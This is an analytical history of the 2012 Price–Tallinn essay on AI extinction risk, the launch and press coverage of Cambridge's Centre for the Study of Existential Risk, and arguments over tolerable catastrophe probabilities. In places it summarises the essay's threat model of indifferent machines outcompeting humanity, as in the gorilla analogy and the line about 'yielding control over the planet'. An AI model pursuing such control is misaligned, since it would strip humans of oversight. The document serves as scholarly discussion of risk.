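Ten years later Price turned the argument into a slogan, after a *Nature* editorial had annoyed him. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, published in June 2023, argued that talk of doom does harm because it encourages countries to race each other to build powerful AI, which suits technology companies, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The editorial ended by dismissing "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Price and Connelly (2023) replied within a month in *Nature and the Machines*, and Price then developed the reply on his own.

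Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials were appalled by the recommendation to delay, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put the real risk at about one launch in 100. Price admits that the engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed, and that nobody has that kind of knowledge about a machine that does not exist yet.

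Price takes his standard of safety from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per ten million flights. He suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species.

The comparison with flying is cruder than it looks, because it sets an accident rate per flight against a one-off risk to the species. Airlines fly tens of millions of times a year, so crashes do happen and investigators learn from them, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. It is also unclear what in AI development would count as one flight. If the one-in-ten-million limit applied to each year, the risk would add up to about one in 100,000 over a century. The losses also differ greatly in scale. For an airliner with 200 people on board, a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal crash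 means 0.00002 expected deaths, against 800 for the species. To bring the expected loss down to that of a single flight, the risk of extinction would have to be about one in 400 trillion.

The physicist Adrian Kent had reached a similarly strict standard by different reasoning. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) examined claims that a particle collider was safe because its chance of destroying the Earth was below two in 100 million. He pointed out that, with about six billion people alive, this limit still allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. He calculated that the risk would have to be no higher than about one in a thousand trillion per year to be consistent with official policy on radiation. Price's principle is sound, but his own example sets the threshold for action much too high.

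Price's reply to *Nature* only partly succeeds. He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the fears of scientists such as Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley. He also argues that wrongly ignoring the danger would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to set it aside. But the two complaints in the editorial were about the effects of talking about extinction, and such talk can start an arms race or help the wrong people even if the danger is real.

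### Where do the numbers come from?

Nobody can measure a probability of one in ten million for an event that has never happened. According to a published interview, Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Kent found no calculation that might have produced this figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had probably made it up.

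In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain why very small risk estimates deserve particular suspicion. When an expert calculates a risk, the figure depends on the calculation being right. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake, and in that case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the official figure. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a tiny number as reassurance about AI, although it doesn't provide a better estimate.

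Price replies that rough estimates by experts are unavoidable in managing risk, because doing nothing is also a choice. He concedes more to the objection known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by describing a sufficiently enormous disaster, however unlikely. If tiny probabilities always counted, the principle could forbid almost anything. AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and a one-in-ten-million chance of saving everybody is worth the same 800 lives. Without evidence, remote possibilities like these cancel out. Price answers that people have to rely on experts to say which dangers are credible, and that for AI the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". That is a reasonable defence, but it means the argument now depends mostly on expert judgement and much less on the example of the suspicious package.

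*Nature*'s worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects or its benefits. Respondents were much more concerned about immediate harms, and apocalyptic headlines did not reduce that concern. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate should not be "either-or", which is also Price's view. But the experiments measured public concern, and money and officials' time are harder to share between present and existential risks. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* recommended in 2025 that policymakers spend most of their effort on more urgent risks, while making sure they understand the existential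 one.

### Research or a halt?

Price and Tallinn asked only for research, and a small probability is enough to justify that because research is fairly cheap and gives up none of AI's benefits. A small probability gives much less support for stopping AI altogether. If the risk were one in ten million, a halt would save at most 800 expected lives, and losing a single important medical advance could easily cause more deaths than that. Price did not want a halt either. Price (2016), in *We need the best of human intelligence*, uses another of Tallinn's comparisons, in which humanity travels into space in a fleet of giant ships and has to work out where they are going as well as make them safe.

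The same arithmetic can support much stronger measures if the probability is higher. In May 2023 many AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres, and the researchers should call for the systems to be eliminated instead of trying to make them safe. The challenge is fair, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, and only enormous benefits could outweigh them. But a halt would be justified only if it lowered the risk, which would depend on whether other companies and countries stopped too and whether anyone used the time to make the machines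 safer.

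## How was the essay received, and what part did it play in launching CSER?

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the essay in August 2012. In their closing note in The Conversation, Price and Tallinn described CSER as "a new project to establish" a centre, and for the next three months few people outside their own circles paid it much attention. The university announced the project on Sunday 25 November, and about two days later Google News listed 119 sources for the story. Most people who reacted publicly to Price and Tallinn's ideas were therefore responding to the announcement and to Price's interviews about it, and many of them may never have seen the essay.

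### The gorillas reappear

The University of Cambridge did not mention the essay in its announcement, but it made most of the essay's arguments about AI, sometimes in nearly the same words.

| | Essay, August 2012 | Announcement, November 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level intelligence is possible | Nature put it in "skull-sized boxes" | Biology managed it "in a container the size of our skulls" |
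| Machines will catch up | A rising curve and a horizontal line "seem destined to intersect" | It is "irresponsible" to assume that the rising curve will stay below the bar |
| The turning point | Computers become better programmers than people | Computers match people at writing programs |
| Gorillas | People "control the environment in ways that are detrimental to their continuing survival" | People "control the environments in ways that suit us, but are detrimental to their survival" |
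| Who makes the gorilla comparison | "The pessimists" | Price |

The gorilla sentences are so similar that whoever wrote the announcement probably worked from the essay, unless Price was repeating himself from memory. Most of the changes make the claims bolder. In August, the essay attributed the comparison to pessimists, who said that hostility was not "on the whole" the reason gorillas were dying out, which allowed for deliberate killing. In November, Price made the comparison in his own name and without the qualification.

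The university also replaced the essay's suspicious package with a "Pandora's box" moment, and left out its references to corporations and to insects on the windscreen. More seriously, it left out Price and Tallinn's evolutionary explanation of why machines might be indifferent to people.

Techdirt's *Cambridge Proposes New Centre To Study Ways Technology May Make Humans Extinct* (2012) made one of the better early criticisms of the argument. It called the project reasonable and its founders level-headed, but objected that they assumed an intelligent machine would also have "a human's motivation for dominance, expansion, or procreation". Price and Tallinn had denied this in the essay. Techdirt quoted the announcement, in which Price talks of competing for resources with "the dominant species", which a reader could easily take as a prediction of ambitious machines. The essay would not have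 fully answered the objection, because Price did not give his furniture example, which explains why an indifferent machine might try to acquire resources, until two months after the announcement.

### "Terminator studies"

The Associated Press interviewed Price, and newspapers as far away as the Philippines ran the story. In *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Inquirer, 2012), Price sums up the essay's main worry as "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". *Will machines kill mankind?* (Legge, 2012) used the same remarks in the Independent. Neither report quotes the essay.

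The BBC also printed the remark about machines that are not malicious, crediting it to a different agency, AFP. But the BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* has a picture of the Terminator at the top and says the scientists thought it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a robot uprising. "Dangerous" was Price's word, but the agency stories do not report him mentioning an uprising, which would need machines with a grievance. The BBC listed the centre's subjects as biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change, leaving out AI.

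The BBC took its other main quotation from CSER's website, where the founders had written that the difficulty of assessing the risks was itself "a cause for concern, given how much is at stake". The Canadian magazine Maclean's used the same sentence in *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines*. "Technophobes" is an odd description of a group that included a founder of Skype. The quoted sentence had already appeared in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012), a notice published on 29 June, five weeks before the essay.

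British tabloids seem to have supplied the label "Terminator studies". The Indian paper Millennium Post took it from the Daily Mail for *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), and Fox News took its version from The Sun for *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University*. The first sentence of the Fox News article describes top scientists studying "threats posed to humanity by robots", and the third lists the centre's four subjects as AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology.

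The Fox report also contains more of the essay than any other news report. It attributes two statements to Price, one listing the fields in which machines have "trumped human performance" and the other warning that people risk "yielding control over the planet" to indifferent intelligences. Neither is in the university's announcement, and both match the essay almost word for word. Somebody at a newspaper had probably copied them from the essay without naming it or crediting Tallinn. The second statement omits the essay's qualification that machines need to match people only in the areas that matter to technological progress. Price and Tallinn had also introduced it as part of "this pessimistic view", but Fox presented it as Price's own view.

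The essay's gorilla comparison reached readers of Complex, an American site about popular culture, at third or fourth hand. Complex's *New Cambridge Research Center Aims to Save Us From Robopocalypse* (2012) says that Price made the comparison in an interview with The Register, a British technology site, but the words are from the university's announcement.

Nicholas Carr was unusual in quoting the essay at length and crediting it. He introduced it on his blog, Rough Type, as a "recent article" that explained the purpose of the new centre, which is roughly what the founders had wanted it to do. One of his readers wrote that the whole endeavour was stupid if the centre was going to study a war with machines "and not climate change or antibiotic resistance", though climate change had been on the founders' list of risks from the start.

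Another reader of the coverage counted references to the Terminator films in 16 of the news stories. Eight had a picture from the films and eleven mentioned them in the text. Only the New Scientist story used neither the Terminator nor HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), as that story was titled, listed runaway robots alongside nuclear war, engineered plagues and climate change, and quoted Rees first.

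The journalists' focus on robots was partly excusable, because the university's announcement opened with Good's ultra-intelligent machine and spent most of its length on AI. It gave biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change little more than a mention each. AI was also the only risk for which the project had recommended a popular introduction, which was the essay itself. Reporters would therefore have found only one danger explained in any detail. The essay may have tilted the coverage towards robots in this way, even though few reporters seem to have read it.

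### The trouble with looking silly

The technology writer Wendy Grossman was glad that the founders were thinking about these risks, but in net.wars' *Robot wars* (2012) she complained that everyone else was thinking about "KILLER ROBOTS". She had just taken part in a radio discussion with the same focus, though she considered synthetic biology a much more immediate danger. She argued that people, like other animals, instinctively credit things that move by themselves with more intelligence, so a robot vacuum cleaner seems cleverer than a modern dishwasher even though it isn't.

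Grossman also thought that the real threat from killer machines had nothing to do with superhuman intelligence. That month, Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Grossman pointed out that keeping a person in charge might not help much, because operators with seconds to decide tend to accept whatever the machine suggests. Price and Tallinn had not discussed weapons. They were concerned with machines that people can no longer control, but machines can do a great deal of harm well before that, as Grossman showed.

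Anders Sandberg, whose roadmap for brain emulation was the source of the date given in the essay, collected the robot headlines on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. He thought that newspapers liked the contrast between staid Cambridge and a wild threat, illustrated it with images their readers already knew, and then copied one another. He worried that this would affect research, because people decide very quickly whether an idea is silly, usually from superficial features, and anything associated with a silly idea starts to look silly too. An investigation of AI risk could then be seen as just a story about boffins and Terminators.

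Price had expected this problem. He told the Associated Press that people tended to regard the subject as "a flakey concern", but that dismissing it was dangerous when nobody knew how serious the risks were or when they might arrive. In the announcement he called the embarrassment "an additional danger". If serious researchers avoid a subject because it sounds like science fiction, a real risk can go unstudied, and the lack of serious research keeps the subject sounding like science fiction.

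This is a good reason not to dismiss AI risk just because it is ridiculed, but it doesn't show that the risk deserves funding, since the same could be said of any danger that sounds absurd. Sandberg's example was the risk of somebody summoning demons, which no sensible funder would pay to investigate. He thought AI was more like an asteroid that astronomers disagree will hit the Earth, because experts disagree about AI too and a modest amount of work could teach us a lot. To accept that comparison, a reader needs some reason to take the danger seriously. Price and Tallinn had offered reasons in their essay, but an agency story with room for four or five remarks by Price could hardly include them.

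One critic who did read the essay was an English professor who studied superheroes. He found it through the reading list on CSER's website, which he had given to his book club. In early 2013 he replied with a satirical open letter in The Hooded Utilitarian, *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*. "Why do you talk about technology as a species?" he asked. He argued that warnings about a superior race that will not share our values belong to the nineteenth century and carry its fears about racial purity and its enthusiasm for eugenics. He noted that George Bernard Shaw had predicted in 1903 that people would welcome the Superman because they would imagine him as themselves with bigger brains. Price and Tallinn had given much the same warning about intelligent machines.

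This criticism is fair to the gorilla comparison, in which Price and Tallinn do cast machines as a rival species. It is less fair to the rest of the essay, where they argue that machines are not products of evolution. The professor also mixed their words with quotations from other works on the list, including a well-known line by the programmer Bill Joy, and addressed all of it to CSER as "you".

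By then, critics had a more prominent target, Price's article for the *New York Times*. Eyal Dechter, who was working on an AI algorithm, replied within three days in *Is AI scary?* (2013), writing that he was "not remotely worried".

### A centre without premises

CSER did not yet exist in any practical sense when it made headlines. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's group in Oxford, said so at the time and described the publicity as a deliberate and well-orchestrated "media splash". The following summer, as CSER's acting manager, he reported that the announcement had come before the founders had a physical centre or long-term funding.

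Tallinn's seed money paid for lectures, workshops and grant-writing, and bought some of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from Oxford. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) hosted the centre. In January 2013 the founders and FHI had applied to the European Research Council for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk", with the economist Partha Dasgupta and Bostrom among its leaders. The bid got through two rounds, and Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped to hire a full research team in the spring of 2014 if it succeeded. The bid probably failed, or at least didn't succeed on that timetable. A list of research staff in *Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge case study for a 2021 assessment of British research, shows nobody starting at the centre before April 2015.

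The essay played little part in any of this. The project already had its three founders, a name and a public statement of its aims before August 2012, and Tallinn had been giving money to such work for years. The reputations of Price, Rees and the university probably did most to attract advisers such as Stephen Hawking. Chalmers, whose paper Price and Tallinn had recommended in the essay, also joined the board. The people involved do not seem to have regarded the essay as the project's beginning either. The university dates the centre to November 2012, the month of the announcement, and CSER held its tenth-anniversary panel in 2021, counting from the taxi ride in Copenhagen.

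Price and Tallinn's essay supplied most of the AI argument in the announcement, including the gorilla comparison that newspapers repeated. Its contribution is hard to isolate, since Price would presumably have made similar points to reporters without having written it. He used the longest-lasting phrase, about intelligence escaping "the constraints of biology", in the announcement and in interviews but not in the essay. Three years later, CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* again begins the case for a new AI centre with machines "freed of biological constraints".

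### Funding, talent and reputation

At the anniversary panel, Tallinn recalled that in 2011 the field had too little money, too few talented researchers and no academic reputation. He thought academics needed all three before they would bet on the subject. According to CSER (2021), he believed that reputation had improved greatly, partly because a centre now had both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its title. He also remembered that the founders had different visions for the centre: one with close links to the British government, one that would make the topic more influential in the world, and one for hard academic research.

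Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist and one of the centre's first postdoctoral researchers, told the panel that in her first week *Wired* ran articles about supermen saving the world and the top ten risks, which did not fit the much more careful discussions in the office. She worried that people would dismiss the centre as hype, as "flakey doom-mongering", or as another way for Rees to publish books. Price had also used the word "flakey" in 2012 to describe how other people saw the subject. Sundaram thought the field had become much more serious by 2021. A speaker at the centre's anniversary could be expected to say this, but she could point to a real change of method. Researchers had stopped telling scientists that they were a risk and had begun working with them to reduce it.

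Most of the money for AI went to a separate institution. In 2015 the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, to study both the near and the distant effects of AI. CSER continued to work on AI too. Its case study gives most prominence to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report written with FHI and others, and credits it with persuading OpenAI to delay publishing some of its results in early 2019. OpenAI staff helped write the report, so it is hard to tell whether the report influenced OpenAI or OpenAI influenced the report. The report is also about people using AI to do harm, whereas Price and Tallinn had worried about machines that might do harm without malice on anyone's part.

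The centre's influence is easier to trace elsewhere. Its researchers recommended a parliamentary group to represent future generations, then helped MPs and peers set one up. The group's coordinator said it would not exist without their work. By 2021 CSER had held more than 35 expert workshops and received over 60 visitors. These claims come from a case study that the university wrote to win credit for its research, but outsiders can check them.

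Funding was still a problem ten years after CSER was announced. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tallinn had also helped to found, gave $1 million, which let CSER fund a director's post for five years. Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023 and joined Price in replying to *Nature* that summer. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) lists 24 publications for 2022, including papers on catastrophic climate change and on huge volcanic eruptions, although Price had given volcanoes as an example of what the centre would leave to others.

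### CSER in 2026

CSER is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the Leverhulme centre and a centre for "human-inspired" AI. It studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, whether or not technology causes them. In May 2026 the University of Cambridge introduced Professor S. M. Amadae as CSER's new director in an item about an open course on nuclear weapons, which included a warning that a new arms race might be under way.

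The University of Cambridge now also offers degrees in the centre's subject. Its master's course in Global Risk and Resilience covers what drives catastrophic risks, how governments might reduce them and what irresponsible research in the field looks like. Students learn to "construct and deconstruct engaging narratives about global risk". The university also offers a doctorate, and promises doctoral students access to CSER's network of supervisors and collaborators. Applications for both courses close on 8 December 2026 for entry in October 2027.
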